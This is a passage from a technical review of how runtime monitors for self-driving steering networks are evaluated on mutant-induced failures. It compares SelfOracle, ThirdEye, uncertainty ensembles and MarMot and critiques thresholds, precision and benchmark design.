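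Grewal and colleagues used the same collection of simulations but report 265 failures, 84 fewer. They do not explain the difference in their description of the dataset. They give the number of severe-weather runs first as seven and then as 21, so they may have left some runs out. How they measured time could also have reduced the number of failures.

Stocco and colleagues had treated 15 frames as one second throughout. Grewal and colleagues point out that the three sets of runs were recorded on different machines at different frame rates, so they calculated the actual rate of each run instead. Jahangirova and colleagues had measured 15 frames a second on their own hardware, but a faster computer may record more. At 30 frames a second, 15 frames last half a second, so the window meant to lie between three and two seconds before the failure would lie between 1.5 seconds and one second before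 it, and a monitor would seem to warn earlier than it did. At 10 frames a second, the same window would lie between 4.5 and three seconds before the failure, which would make the monitor's task harder than intended.

Correcting the frame rate may also reduce the number of failures counted. If a car fails again soon after the simulator puts it back on the road, the two failures may be less than three seconds of driving apart, and an evaluator might discard the second or merge it with the first. Whatever the cause, the two studies evaluated monitors on different sets of failures, so their scores are not directly comparable.

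### Measuring bad driving before a failure

When only leaving the track counts as a failure, a car that swerves from one edge of the lane to the other gets the same label as a car that drives perfectly. Jahangirova and colleagues looked for finer measures of driving quality and used mutants to turn those measures into pass-fail rules.

They started with research on human drivers, such as experiments on how phone calls or lack of sleep affect driving. From 281 papers they extracted 126 measures, including the variation in speed and the distance from the lane centre. They kept 26 that made sense in the Udacity simulator, which has no other traffic.

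To find out which of these 26 measures reflect what people consider good driving, the researchers showed short video clips to 63 licensed drivers, who rated the driving from 1 to 5. Each questionnaire had five clips of an unmutated DAVE-2 model, five of a mutant that drove badly without crashing, and one of a crash to identify inattentive participants. With all tracks pooled, 13 of the measures correlated significantly with the ratings. The average distance from the lane centre had the strongest correlation, at −0.64, so people gave lower ratings to cars that strayed further. Agreement between participants was only fair, even after the researchers dropped two questionnaires on which it was lower.

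A pass-fail rule sets a limit $t_i$ for each measure $m_i$. On a stretch of road $x$, the car passes if

$$m_1(x) \le t_1 \;\text{ and }\; \dots \;\text{ and }\; m_n(x) \le t_n.$$

The inequality is reversed for measures that fall as driving gets worse. If the rule is to raise no false alarms on the undamaged model, each limit has to equal the worst value that this model reaches anywhere. Suppose the model's greatest distance from the lane centre is 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.4 metres on four stretches. The limit is then 1.4 metres, and a mutant that strays by 1.1 metres passes. If the researchers accept a false alarm on one of the four stretches, they can lower the limit to 0.8 metres, and the mutant fails. With several measures, they use a solver to choose the stretches on which to allow false alarms, so that the rule detects as much of the mutants' bad driving as possible.

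Jahangirova and colleagues used DeepMutation++ and DeepCrime to make 50 mutants each of two steering networks, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur. They excluded 39 of the 100 because the car crashed or crossed a line. Of the rest, they used the 28 DAVE-2 mutants to set the limits and the 33 Chauffeur mutants to test the rules. A mutant counted as killed if it broke the rule on at least one stretch of road.

| Rule | False alarms on undamaged Chauffeur | Mutants killed |
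|---|---|---|
| One measure | 0% | 1 of 33 |
| Two measures | 7% | 33 of 33 |
| Five measures | 0% | 21 of 33 |
| Seven measures | 0% | 24 of 33 |

The 7% false-alarm rate for two measures means that the undamaged Chauffeur broke the rule on two of 28 stretches of road. By the standard applied to the mutants, the undamaged model would count as killed too, so the perfect result for two measures is weaker evidence than the result for seven measures, which killed 73% of the mutants with no false alarms. The 73% is probably still somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the best of several rules without false alarms that the researchers compared on the same Chauffeur networks.

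Such rules could add a label for stretches where a mutant drives badly but recovers. Under the on-or-off flag, an alarm during such a stretch does not predict a labelled failure, although a passenger might well want the alarm. Stocco and colleagues plan to detect erratic driving in future work. A monitor evaluation would also need to select differently from the 2021 mutants, because Jahangirova and colleagues excluded every car that crashed or crossed a line, including 22 of the 50 driven by DAVE-2 mutants. Those cars are the most likely to supply failures.

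## How monitors perform on mutant failures

Three studies, from 2022, 2023 and 2024, evaluated monitors on failures of mutated driving models. Each monitor computes a running score from the camera images and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Depending on the monitor, the score measures how unusual the image looks, which pixels influence the steering, how much several predictions disagree, or how the steering reacts to a change in the image.

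### Reconstructing the camera image

SelfOracle, the monitor that Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella designed, uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then tries to restore it. The version in the mutant studies compresses each image to just two numbers. It has learned only from the kind of images that the driving model trained on, so it restores a sunny road fairly well and a snowy one badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original image $x$ and the restored image $x'$:

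$$e = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i}(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $W$, $H$ and $C$ are the image's width, height and number of colour channels.

One odd frame can raise this error without affecting the driving, so the original SelfOracle smooths the errors with a filter that combines each one with earlier ones. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues reported that SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures in bad weather and darkness, up to six seconds ahead, but they did not test it on mutants.

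### Mapping what influences the steering

ThirdEye needs access to the driving model. For each image it computes an *attention map*, which gives every pixel a value for how much the steering angle would change if that pixel changed slightly. If $f$ is the driving model, the map is the derivative

$$h(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}.$$

These derivatives vary a lot between almost identical images. ThirdEye therefore uses SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to 20 copies of the image and averages their maps. In an example from Stocco and colleagues, the high values lay along the two edges of the road during normal driving, but shortly before a failure many were in the background.

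ThirdEye can turn the maps into a score in three ways. The *heatmap average* is the mean value of a map. The *heatmap derivative* is the average change from one map to the next, on the theory that constant shifts in the network's attention indicate uncertainty. The *heatmap reconstruction loss* follows SelfOracle's method and measures how poorly an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving reconstructs a map.

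The published formula for the heatmap derivative adds up signed differences. Taken literally, it would miss attention moving from the road edge to a tree, because the loss in one place cancels the gain in the other. The tool probably uses absolute differences, since all the reported scores were positive.

### Disagreement between predictions

Grewal and colleagues tested two monitors that estimate a driving model's uncertainty. Each monitor's score is the variance of several predictions for the same image. *Monte Carlo dropout* produces these predictions by leaving dropout switched on while the car drives. A *deep ensemble* produces them with several networks that have the same design and training data but different random initial weights.

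Suppose five networks steer 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 degrees on one image and −2, 3, 8, 12 and 19 degrees on another. The average is 8 degrees for both images, but the variance is 0.4 for the first and 52.4 for the second. Networks that have learned the same thing from similar training images should agree on images like those, but nothing in their training forces them to agree on unfamiliar ones.

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles don't work with a single finished DAVE-2 network, so Grewal and colleagues trained their own networks. For Monte Carlo dropout, they added a dropout layer between each pair of layers and tried dropout rates from 5% to 35%, with 2 to 128 predictions per image. At rates above 40%, the car could not complete a lap. For the ensembles, they trained 138 networks and combined them into 30 ensembles of 2 to 120 networks. They kept only networks that drove several laps in sunshine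 without incident.

The mutants' drives had already been recorded, so the ensembles seem to have processed the mutants' camera images without using the mutants themselves. The score would then have measured how much the driving outputs of healthy networks differed in the mutant's position. ThirdEye, by contrast, computed its maps from the mutants.

### Setting the threshold

None of these monitors learns from examples of failure, because nobody can collect a representative set of them. The threshold has to come from nominal runs. In the 2022 and 2024 studies, the researchers cut these runs into windows of about one second, took the highest score in each window, and fitted a Gamma distribution to the results. This is a family of skewed curves for positive numbers, with density

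$$p(s) = \frac{s^{\kappa-1}e^{-s/\theta}}{\Gamma(\kappa)\,\theta^{\kappa}},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the shape and $\theta$ the scale. They then chose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and set the threshold $\gamma$ so that a share $\alpha$ of the fitted distribution lies above it.

The table gives an example with $\kappa = 4$ and $\theta = 1$, so the average score is 4. The last column converts the false-alarm rate into driving time, assuming one-second windows.

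| False-alarm rate | Threshold | One false alarm every |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8 | 20 seconds |
| 1% | 10.0 | 100 seconds |
| 0.1% | 13.1 | 17 minutes |
| 0.01% | 15.9 | 2.8 hours |

Stocco and colleagues used a false alarm rate of 5% throughout, which they describe as consistent with earlier work. That rate means three false alarms a minute, which no driver would tolerate. Grewal and colleagues tried rates as low as 0.001%, but a lap contains only a few hundred windows, so these low rates rely on the fitted curve being accurate at scores far beyond any they observed.

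Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, found that the scores of some monitors followed no standard distribution. So instead of deriving thresholds from a fitted curve, they set each one 10% above the highest score in a set of nominal drives.

### Precision, recall and F3

Let $TP$ be the number of failures that a monitor predicted, $FN$ the number it missed, and $FP$ the number of false alarms. Besides recall, the studies report *precision*, the share of alarms that were correct:

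$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

The *F3 score* combines the two:

$$F_3 = \frac{10 \cdot \text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{9\cdot\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{10\,TP}{10\,TP + 9\,FN + FP}.$$

In the F3 score, each missed failure counts nine times as much as a false alarm. If there are 100 failures, a monitor that predicts 90 of them with 90 false alarms scores 83%, while one that predicts 50 with no false alarms scores 53%. Stocco and colleagues justify this weighting on the grounds that a false alarm annoys the driver, while a missed failure can cause a crash.

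Precision also depends on how many failures the test set contains. If a monitor raises 20 false alarms on the nominal runs and predicts every failure, its precision is 50% with 20 failures and 92% with 230. Mutants cause far more failures than bad weather does, so a monitor can have higher precision on mutants without raising fewer false alarms.

### ThirdEye and SelfOracle in 2022

Stocco and colleagues were the first to compare the two monitors on mutants. They counted an alarm only if it fell in a one-second window at a set distance from the failure. The table gives their results for the highest score in each window, with precision and F3 averaged over the three distances.

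| Monitor | Recall at 1 s | Recall at 2 s | Recall at 3 s | Precision | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, heatmap average | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 98% |
| ThirdEye, heatmap derivative | 100% | 99% | 100% | 69% | 96% |
| ThirdEye, reconstruction loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 96% |
| SelfOracle | 97% | 70% | 54% | 48% | 69% |

The simplest version of ThirdEye, which averages the attention heatmap, did best on mutants. Stocco and colleagues still recommended the other two versions, which had slightly higher F3 scores when failures in bad weather were included. The researchers had predicted that attention maps would become fainter during bad driving, but this version raises an alarm when the average is high. Since it reached a recall of 100% on mutants, their maps must have been brighter than usual at some point in every window.

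SelfOracle's falling recall is to be expected of a monitor that examines only the image, because the road looks familiar until the mutant has steered the car somewhere unusual. The car is usually somewhere unusual one second before the failure, but three seconds before, it may still be in the middle of its lane.

The same effect is clearer with the *average* score in each window, where SelfOracle's recall was 59% at one second, 9% at two and 3% at three. A monitor that raised the alarm in a random 5% of windows would have done slightly better at three seconds. With the highest score, one unusual frame is enough for an alarm, which probably accounts for much of the 54%. The F3 score of ThirdEye's heatmap derivative also fell, from 96% with the highest score to 80% with the average. Stocco and colleagues note that taking the highest score also raises the threshold, so only an experiment could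 show which choice is better.

ThirdEye's recall hardly changed with distance from the failure. Stocco and colleagues attribute this to a mutant's uncertainty being fairly high all the time, which would also make alarms likely when no failure is near.

The precision figures are hard to reconcile with the 5% false-alarm rate. If a monitor predicts nearly all of about 230 failures with 69% precision, it raises roughly 100 false alarms. The nominal laps that Grewal and colleagues later used for timing had about 5,500 images each, or about 370 windows of 15 frames, so a 5% rate would give fewer than 20 false alarms per lap. Stocco and colleagues define false alarms as alarms on nominal runs, but elsewhere they write that they measured precision in anomalous conditions, so they may have counted some alarms during the mutants' own drives. If not, the false-alarm rate on nominal runs must have been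 well above 5%.

### The comparison of 2024

Grewal and colleagues reused the recordings and compared their uncertainty monitors with SelfOracle and the heatmap-derivative version of ThirdEye. They reported each monitor's results at the false-alarm rate where it performed best. The table gives precision and F3 for the mutants only, again averaged over the three distances.

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Recall at 1 s | Recall at 2 s | Recall at 3 s | Precision | F3 |
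|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.1% | 100% | 96% | 81% | 100% | 93% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.1% | 100% | 97% | 87% | 100% | 95% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 0.1% | 100% | 97% | 81% | 98% | 93% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 predictions | 1% | 100% | 98% | 88% | 63% | 90% |
| ThirdEye | 5% | 99% | 97% | 91% | 43% | 84% |
| SelfOracle | 1% | 82% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 57% |

The ensemble of ten networks and ThirdEye both predicted 95% of the failures on average, and at three seconds ThirdEye predicted slightly more. The ensemble performed better overall because it raised no false alarms, while more than half of ThirdEye's alarms were false. Ensembles of more than ten networks did no better on mutants.

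These scores are probably somewhat too high for all the monitors, because Grewal and colleagues chose the false-alarm rates using the same failures on which they reported results. The uncertainty monitors benefited more from this kind of selection, because the researchers tried 63 combinations of settings for Monte Carlo dropout and 30 ensembles and presented the best three of each, but tried only one version each of ThirdEye and SelfOracle.

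Small ensembles were also the fastest monitors. On a desktop processor without a graphics card, the ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image and the ensemble of ten took less than 5. SelfOracle took 12.8 milliseconds, the ensemble of 50 took 17.7, and Monte Carlo dropout took 13.6 with 32 predictions and 46.9 with 128. At 15 images a second, a monitor has about 67 milliseconds for each image, so all of these could keep up.

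ThirdEye was about 105 times slower than the ensembles. If that factor refers to the ensemble of five, ThirdEye took about a quarter of a second per image. Each attention map requires 20 forward and backward passes through the network, which a graphics card would speed up considerably. Memory use ranged from 635 megabytes for Monte Carlo dropout to 27.6 gigabytes for SelfOracle. The SelfOracle figure seems far too large for an autoencoder of this kind, so it is probably due more to the implementation than to the method.

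### A reversed ranking

ThirdEye performed much better than SelfOracle overall in 2022, but SelfOracle performed better in 2024 on recordings from the same collection. The table gives the F3 scores by cause of failure.

| Failures | ThirdEye 2022 | SelfOracle 2022 | ThirdEye 2024 | SelfOracle 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 80% | 33% | 66% | 92% |
| Milder weather | 80% | 69% | 47% | 76% |
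| Mutants | 96% | 69% | 84% | 57% |
| Average of the three | 85% | 57% | 66% | 75% |

On mutants, ThirdEye led by 27 points both times. The reversal comes entirely from the weather.

Grewal and colleagues gave SelfOracle a stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 5%, and matched the windows to each recording's real frame rate instead of using 15 frames for every recording. They attribute the changed scores to the new windows.

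The stricter threshold explains part of the change in SelfOracle's results, since it should reduce false alarms but miss more failures. On mutants, SelfOracle's precision rose from 48% to 65% while its recall fell from 74% to 57%, and the pattern was the same in milder weather. In severe weather, however, its recall rose from 87% to 95%. Raising a threshold cannot produce extra alarms, so the improvement must come from the new windows or from the different set of failures (265 instead of 349).

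ThirdEye's false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, so a stricter rate cannot explain its decline. One second before a mutant failure, it had about 0.4 false alarms for each correct one in 2022 and about 1.3 in 2024. The smaller number of failures can explain only part of the drop in precision. Even if all 84 missing failures had come from mutants, the false alarms implied by the 2022 figures would give a precision of about 60%, but Grewal and colleagues report 44%. The most likely cause is therefore the windows. Ayerdi and colleagues mention both about 10 and about 30 frames per second for these recordings. At 30 frames per second, correcting the windows would move them further from the failure, which fits the lower recall of both monitors on mutants.

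SelfOracle's reported F3 score for severe weather in the 2022 figures is 33%, but its reported precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an F3 score of about 68%. The table averages results over several weather conditions, and an average of F3 scores need not equal the F3 score calculated from average precision and recall. But no other monitor in the table has a gap nearly as large. If the score were 68%, SelfOracle's overall score for 2022 would be about 69%, and ThirdEye's lead would shrink from 28 points to 16.

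The averaging method also affects the overall ranking. Both studies give the three groups equal weight, although mutants caused two thirds of the failures in 2022. If the proportions were similar in 2024 and each failure counted equally, ThirdEye would score roughly 75% and SelfOracle roughly 66%, so ThirdEye would have stayed ahead. An overall ranking of these monitors therefore depends as much on the mix of failures as on the monitors. ThirdEye still led SelfOracle on mutants after the threshold and windows changed, but both studies used the same mutants, driving model and simulator.

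### Changing the image and checking the steering

MarMot, the monitor that Ayerdi and colleagues developed, borrows an idea from *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether a program's answers to related inputs fit together. If one mirrors a camera image, the steering angle should change sign. MarMot feeds both images to the driving model and uses the discrepancy as its score. For an image with steering angle $a$ and a mirrored image with angle $a_m$, the score is

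$$u = |-a - a_m|.$$

If the model steers 8 degrees right in a bend and 7 degrees left in the mirrored bend, the score is 1. If it instead goes straight in the mirrored bend, the score is 8. Four other versions darken the image, blur it, add noise or change its colours, none of which should affect the steering. MarMot needs only one extra prediction per image and no access to the network's internals.

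Ayerdi and colleagues first tested it on a real vehicle, a small four-wheeled rover that follows a track marked with coloured tape at up to 0.4 metres a second. They trained mutants with DeepCrime's operators for a wrong learning rate, noisy training images and wrong labels, then recorded 30 drives on each of two circuits in which the rover left the track. They also recorded 60 complete laps by milder mutants that stayed on the track, so they could count false alarms on harmless faults.

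Their second test used 18 of the ThirdEye study's mutant recordings. They ignored failures that came fewer than 100 frames after the car was back on the road, which left 180 failures. The table shows the recall of three versions of MarMot and three other monitors. The last column gives the share of harmless mutant laps with a false alarm, on the first and second circuits.

| Monitor | Rover, circuit 1 | Rover, circuit 2 | DAVE-2 recordings | False alarms, harmless mutants |
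|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirrored image | 100% | 100% | 43% | 53%, 23% |
| MarMot, changed colours | 77% | 77% | 88% | 3%, 0% |
| MarMot, added noise | 83% | 83% | 64% | 7%, 0% |
| SelfOracle | 0% | 0% | 79% | 0%, 0% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 53% | 33% | 22% | 43%, 13% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 50% | 33% | 46% | 0%, 0% |

Ayerdi and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if it came at any time before the rover left the track. This is much easier than raising the alarm in a particular second, since the mutants drove for about 40 seconds on the first circuit and 20 on the second. But when they required an alarm at least four seconds ahead, MarMot's results on the rover hardly changed, while those of most other monitors got steadily worse.

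The best version of MarMot differed between the two vehicles, so someone choosing in advance could easily have picked the wrong one. Mirroring the image predicted every failure on the rover but fewer than half in the simulator, where changing the colours worked best. On the rover, mirroring also set off the alarm on many harmless mutants, partly because the threshold was too low. It was the only monitor in the study to score every failing mutant higher than every harmless one, so a higher threshold could have separated the two groups completely.

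The ensemble's recall on the DAVE-2 recordings was 22%, far below the 95% that Grewal and colleagues reported a year later for an ensemble of the same size. Ayerdi and colleagues also calculated the ensemble's *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen nominal drive. Guessing would give 0.5. The ensemble scored 0.42 on the mutants, compared with 0.88 for SelfOracle and 0.94 for the best version of MarMot. Because the AUROC does not depend on a threshold, the different threshold rule that Ayerdi and colleagues used is not the main reason for the ensemble's low recall.

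A more likely reason is that the ensembles contained different kinds of networks. Ayerdi and colleagues built theirs from ten networks with the same injected fault as the mutant. If a fault teaches all ten the same mistake, such as a constant pull to one side, their predictions are similar and the variance stays low. Grewal and colleagues used healthy networks, whose predictions may differ at a position that only a faulty model would steer into. The setup of Ayerdi and colleagues is closer to that of a real car, where developers who had not noticed a mistake in the training data would train every member of the ensemble on that data.

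SelfOracle did well on the DAVE-2 recordings, partly because an alarm just before the failure was early enough. On the rover it missed every mutant failure. Ayerdi and colleagues did not test ThirdEye, and thought its computing demands would probably make it hard to use on small onboard computers. On the rover's computer, even the ensemble took slightly longer than the tenth of a second between images, and Monte Carlo dropout took 0.175 seconds.

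### Newer monitors

There seem to be no published scores on mutants for any monitor from 2025 or 2026, so the figures above describe monitors current between 2019 and 2024, mostly with a driving model from 2016. Recent work uses larger driving systems and other kinds of failure. For example, *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compares Foresee, a new forecasting tool, with SelfOracle in the CARLA simulator. It uses two of the best publicly available driving models and looks for failures by making small changes to the vehicles nearest the car.

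In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) trained monitors on labelled errors of two modern systems, one that maps the lanes and one that plans the car's path. For both systems, a monitor that read the network's internal activity did worse than one that didn't. For the planner, the monitor that read internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. For the lane map, the figures were 0.780 with internal activity and 0.825 with the system's outputs alone.

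The results of Advani and of Ayerdi and colleagues suggest that a monitor can detect a faulty model without examining the inside of the network. MarMot detected most mutant failures from the model's outputs alone. ThirdEye may therefore have outperformed SelfOracle on mutants because SelfOracle uses neither the model's outputs nor its internals.

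## What a high score on mutant failures shows about a monitor

ThirdEye predicted practically every mutant failure in 2022, and small ensembles came close in 2024. A much cruder monitor that never examines the road could have beaten both. Before each drive, it would compute a checksum of the driving model's weights, a short number that changes if any weight changes. If the result differed from the checksum of the undamaged model, the monitor would raise an alarm for the whole drive.

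This monitor would predict every failure on the 20 mutant laps one, two and three seconds ahead, and it would raise no alarms on nominal runs. Its precision, recall and F3 score would all be 100%, even though it cannot distinguish a straight road from a bend that the car is about to miss. It would also be useless against a developer's real mistake, because there would be no undamaged model to supply the reference checksum.

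### Recognising damage or foreseeing a failure

No published monitor is this crude, but one that reads the driving model's internals could similarly detect that the network is abnormal rather than that the car is in danger. ThirdEye's near-constant recall on mutants fits this explanation, and so does the constant uncertainty that Stocco and colleagues say causes it.

The evidence is not all on one side. When a monitor uses the highest score in each window, recall is so close to 100% that any trend over time disappears. The trend shows up when the monitor uses the average score:

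| ThirdEye version | Recall at 1 s | Recall at 2 s | Recall at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap average | 61% | 56% | 59% |
| Heatmap derivative | 99% | 80% | 67% |
| Reconstruction loss | 88% | 65% | 42% |

The heatmap average's alarm rate shows no trend as the failure approaches, which is what one would expect if it only detected that the network was damaged. The other two versions raise the alarm more often as the failure approaches, so their scores must contain some information about when it will happen. In the one mutant failure that Stocco and colleagues plot, the heatmap derivative also spikes a few seconds before the car leaves the road.

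Even so, three seconds before a failure, these two versions were already raising the alarm in 42% and 67% of windows, compared with an intended 5% on nominal runs. Nobody has reported the rate ten or twenty seconds before a failure. The mutants failed more than eleven times per lap. If their laps were about as long as nominal ones, there were roughly 32 one-second windows per failure, and the evaluation examined three of them.

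### A threshold from a different network

ThirdEye computed its attention maps from the mutants, but its threshold came from nominal runs of the undamaged model. This could produce constant alarms without any danger. A fault that doubles the network's sensitivity to its input doubles every value in an attention map, on straight roads as well as in bends. (If the software rescales each map to a fixed range, a change in how the attention is spread could have a similar effect.)

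In the earlier Gamma example, the undamaged model's scores averaged 4, and a threshold of 7.8 gave a 5% false-alarm rate. If a mutant's scores follow the same distribution but are twice as large, about 45% of them exceed this threshold, wherever the car is.

Developers who had made a mistake without noticing it would set the threshold using the faulty model's own drives. The threshold would then double along with the scores, and the alarm rate would fall back to 5%. A monitor could therefore score very well on mutants and miss the same fault in practice, because the evaluation sets the threshold using a healthy model, which the developers of a faulty car would not have.

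### Where the false alarms were counted

These points matter only if the evaluation ignores alarms raised while the mutants drive safely. The ThirdEye paper is unclear about whether it does. It defines false alarms on nominal runs, but it describes precision as measured in "anomalous conditions" and concludes that the false-alarm rate is low in those conditions. The "nominal window" on the conference slide could also be a stretch of the same drive as the failure.

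The 2024 study by Grewal and colleagues helps settle the question, because it used the same procedure and repeated both descriptions almost word for word. Their ensemble of ten networks had a precision of 100% on mutants, meaning no false alarms, and raised the alarm in 87% of the windows three seconds before a failure. If alarms in the rest of the mutants' drives had counted as false, 100% precision would mean that the ensemble raised no alarms in any earlier window of those laps, which is hard to believe. In that study, then, "anomalous conditions" can only describe where the correct alarms came from.

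The 2022 figures suggest the same thing. Twenty mutant laps contain about 7,400 windows, so if ThirdEye's roughly 100 false alarms came from the mutants' drives, the false alarm rate was about 1.3%. It would be strange for the rate on damaged models to be lower than the 5% ThirdEye's threshold allows on the healthy one, especially when ThirdEye raised an alarm in nearly every window just before a failure. Counting only one nominal window per failure can't explain the figures either, because in bad weather there were about two false alarms for each failure.

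The best reading is therefore that both studies counted false alarms only in nominal runs, although ThirdEye would then have more false alarms than a 5% rate should produce. Readers could check this discrepancy against the evaluation scripts listed in *ASE 2022*. If this reading is right, neither study penalises a monitor for sounding the alarm throughout every mutant's drive, and neither supports a claim about false alarms in anomalous conditions.

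### Precision follows the number of failures

The false alarms come from a fixed set of nominal runs, so adding failures raises precision even when the monitor stays the same. The table shows how this affects the F3 score of a monitor that predicts every failure and raises 99 false alarms.

| Failures, all predicted | False alarms | Precision | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 99 | 70% | 96% |
| 60 | 99 | 38% | 86% |
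| 10 | 99 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 9% |

The first row matches the scores of ThirdEye's heatmap derivative on the mutants. The second is close to its results in bad weather, where its precision was 30% to 34% and its F3 score was 80%. Its average recall was nearly the same in all conditions, between 96% and 100%, but the mutants failed more often. ThirdEye's higher F3 score on mutants is therefore no evidence that it predicts their failures better than those caused by weather.

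The F3 score reduces this effect but does not remove it. Ferreira and colleagues list measures that avoid it, such as the share of dangerous inputs a monitor detects when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the safe ones. This share does not depend on how many inputs of each kind the test set contains.

On the road, failures would be far rarer than in any of these test sets. Suppose a mature model leaves the road once in 100 hours and the monitor has a false-alarm rate of only 0.01% with one-second windows, or one false alarm every 2.8 hours. In 100 hours the driver would get about 36 false alarms and at most one correct one, a precision of less than 3%. Drivers might then ignore the correct alarm, and a precision of 70% or 100% on mutants does not help to predict whether they would.

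### Healthy networks watching a mutant's video

The uncertainty monitors of 2024 raise a different problem, because they probably processed the mutants' recordings with healthy networks. Grewal and colleagues do not state this, but the details of their experiment strongly suggest it. They kept only networks that could drive several laps without incident, which a mutant with eleven failures per lap could not do. They would also have needed 200 faulty networks to give each of 20 mutants its own ensemble of ten, but they trained only 138 networks for all their ensembles and describe none of them as mutated.

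The monitor could then detect only the consequences of the fault, such as a car too close to the edge of the road or pointing the wrong way.

The ensemble's recall is better evidence of prediction than ThirdEye's because a healthy ensemble cannot recognise a mutant by its internals. The ensemble's recall also falls from 100% at one second to 87% at three, as expected if the alarms respond to the car's position. Some doubt remains because a mutant that always drives off-centre would produce unusual images throughout the lap, and the evaluation would not penalise the resulting constant alarm.

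However, the result shows little about uncertainty inside a faulty model. Correctly trained networks computed the scores, so the experiment tested whether they could detect from the video that another network was driving badly. It did not test the conclusion that Grewal and colleagues draw from the mutant scores, that Monte Carlo dropout is a reliable metric for "understanding internal model uncertainty".

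Few cars could use such a monitor in this form, because a company with five healthy networks would let one of them steer. The arrangement makes more sense when a fault affects only one copy of the network, as a bit flip in memory does, but then it would be simpler to compare the steering command with that of a healthy copy. A fault in the training data would affect every member of the ensemble, as in the ensemble of Ayerdi and colleagues, which missed most of the DAVE-2 failures.

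### Which mutants and which averages

The ThirdEye test left out mutants that failed consistently from the start. This probably made the test harder for a monitor that only detects damage to the network, because the most heavily damaged networks should be the easiest to detect.

The absence of harmless mutants has the opposite effect. When a damaged model completes its lap, a monitor that recognises damage should raise an alarm, while one that predicts failure should not. Such laps, like those Ayerdi and colleagues recorded with the rover, might have shown whether ThirdEye responded to danger or just to damage.

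The number of failures also overstates how much evidence there is. About 230 failures came from 20 laps, and failures on the same lap share a faulty network. If a monitor either recognises a mutant and predicts all its failures or misses all of them, the benchmark amounts to about 20 independent observations. A monitor that catches all 20 mutants could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 14% of similar mutants. With 230 independent failures, the limit would be 1.3%. Neither study reports results for individual mutants or operators, so readers cannot tell how evenly a monitor's misses were spread across them.

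Averages also hide differences between distances and between sources of failure. Stocco and colleagues write in their introduction that ThirdEye predicted on average 85% more mutant failures than SelfOracle, but their results section gives 35%. The lower figure compares recall averaged over the three distances, 100% against 74%. The higher figure matches the comparison at three seconds alone, 100% against 54%. In the 2024 study, the ensemble of 50 networks had the best overall F3 score, 94% against 92% for the ensemble of ten, but its lead came from severe weather, and the smaller ensemble scored higher on mutants.

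### A better driver can make the monitor worse

Even a monitor that predicts the failures of mutants may miss those of a well-trained model, which fails rarely and perhaps in different ways. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied how a monitor's performance changes as the driving network improves. Instead of mutants, they used one network saved at five stages of its training, and paired each version with the same monitor.

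The network, trained by trial and error, drove a car through a simulated city in CARLA. The monitor, which used no machine learning, measured the distance and relative speed of obstacles with a laser scanner and applied the emergency brake if the car came too close. Terrosi and colleagues tested each version on 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random seeds.

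They first let the network drive without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. Then they replayed the recorded commands with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Without this restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation. They define *coverage* as the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. It is stricter than recall because an alarm that comes too late to stop the car does not count.

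The table shows the results with twice the default number of vehicles.

| Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. The crash rate with the monitor is the rate without it multiplied by the share of crashes that the monitor fails to prevent, which gives 0.69 × 0.25 for version 2 and 0.51 × 0.40 for version 5. That share was 60% higher for version 5, which more than offset its lower crash rate without the monitor.

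Suppose, for example, that without the monitor an early version of the network would cause 80 crashes into parked cars and 20 into pedestrians who step out suddenly. The monitor prevents 95% of the first kind and 20% of the second, so its coverage is 80%, and 20 crashes still happen. More training cuts the crashes into parked cars to 10 before the monitor intervenes, but leaves those into pedestrians at 20. Coverage drops to about 45% because the monitor now faces mostly crashes that it handles badly. The car is still slightly safer, with 16.5 crashes instead of 20. It becomes less safe only if crashes into pedestrians get more frequent, for instance because the network has learned to drive faster.

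Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists, not that it is common. At the end of its training, their car still crashed about once every 2 to 3.5 kilometres without the monitor. The effect was also inconsistent. Between versions 1 and 2, the crash rate fell at every level of traffic, while coverage stayed the same or rose slightly. Their monitor, a laser scanner that measures distances, is also very different from one that analyses a steering network.

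The study is still evidence against using a monitor's recall on mutants to estimate how often the finished model will have unpredicted failures. The estimate would be the finished model's failure rate multiplied by the share of mutant failures the monitor misses. With one failure in 100 hours and a recall of 95% on mutants, the estimate is one unpredicted failure every 2,000 hours. If recall on the finished model's own failures is only 60%, the car would actually have one every 250 hours. When Terrosi and colleagues applied version 2's coverage to version 5, averaging over all levels of traffic, they underestimated the crash rate by 39%.

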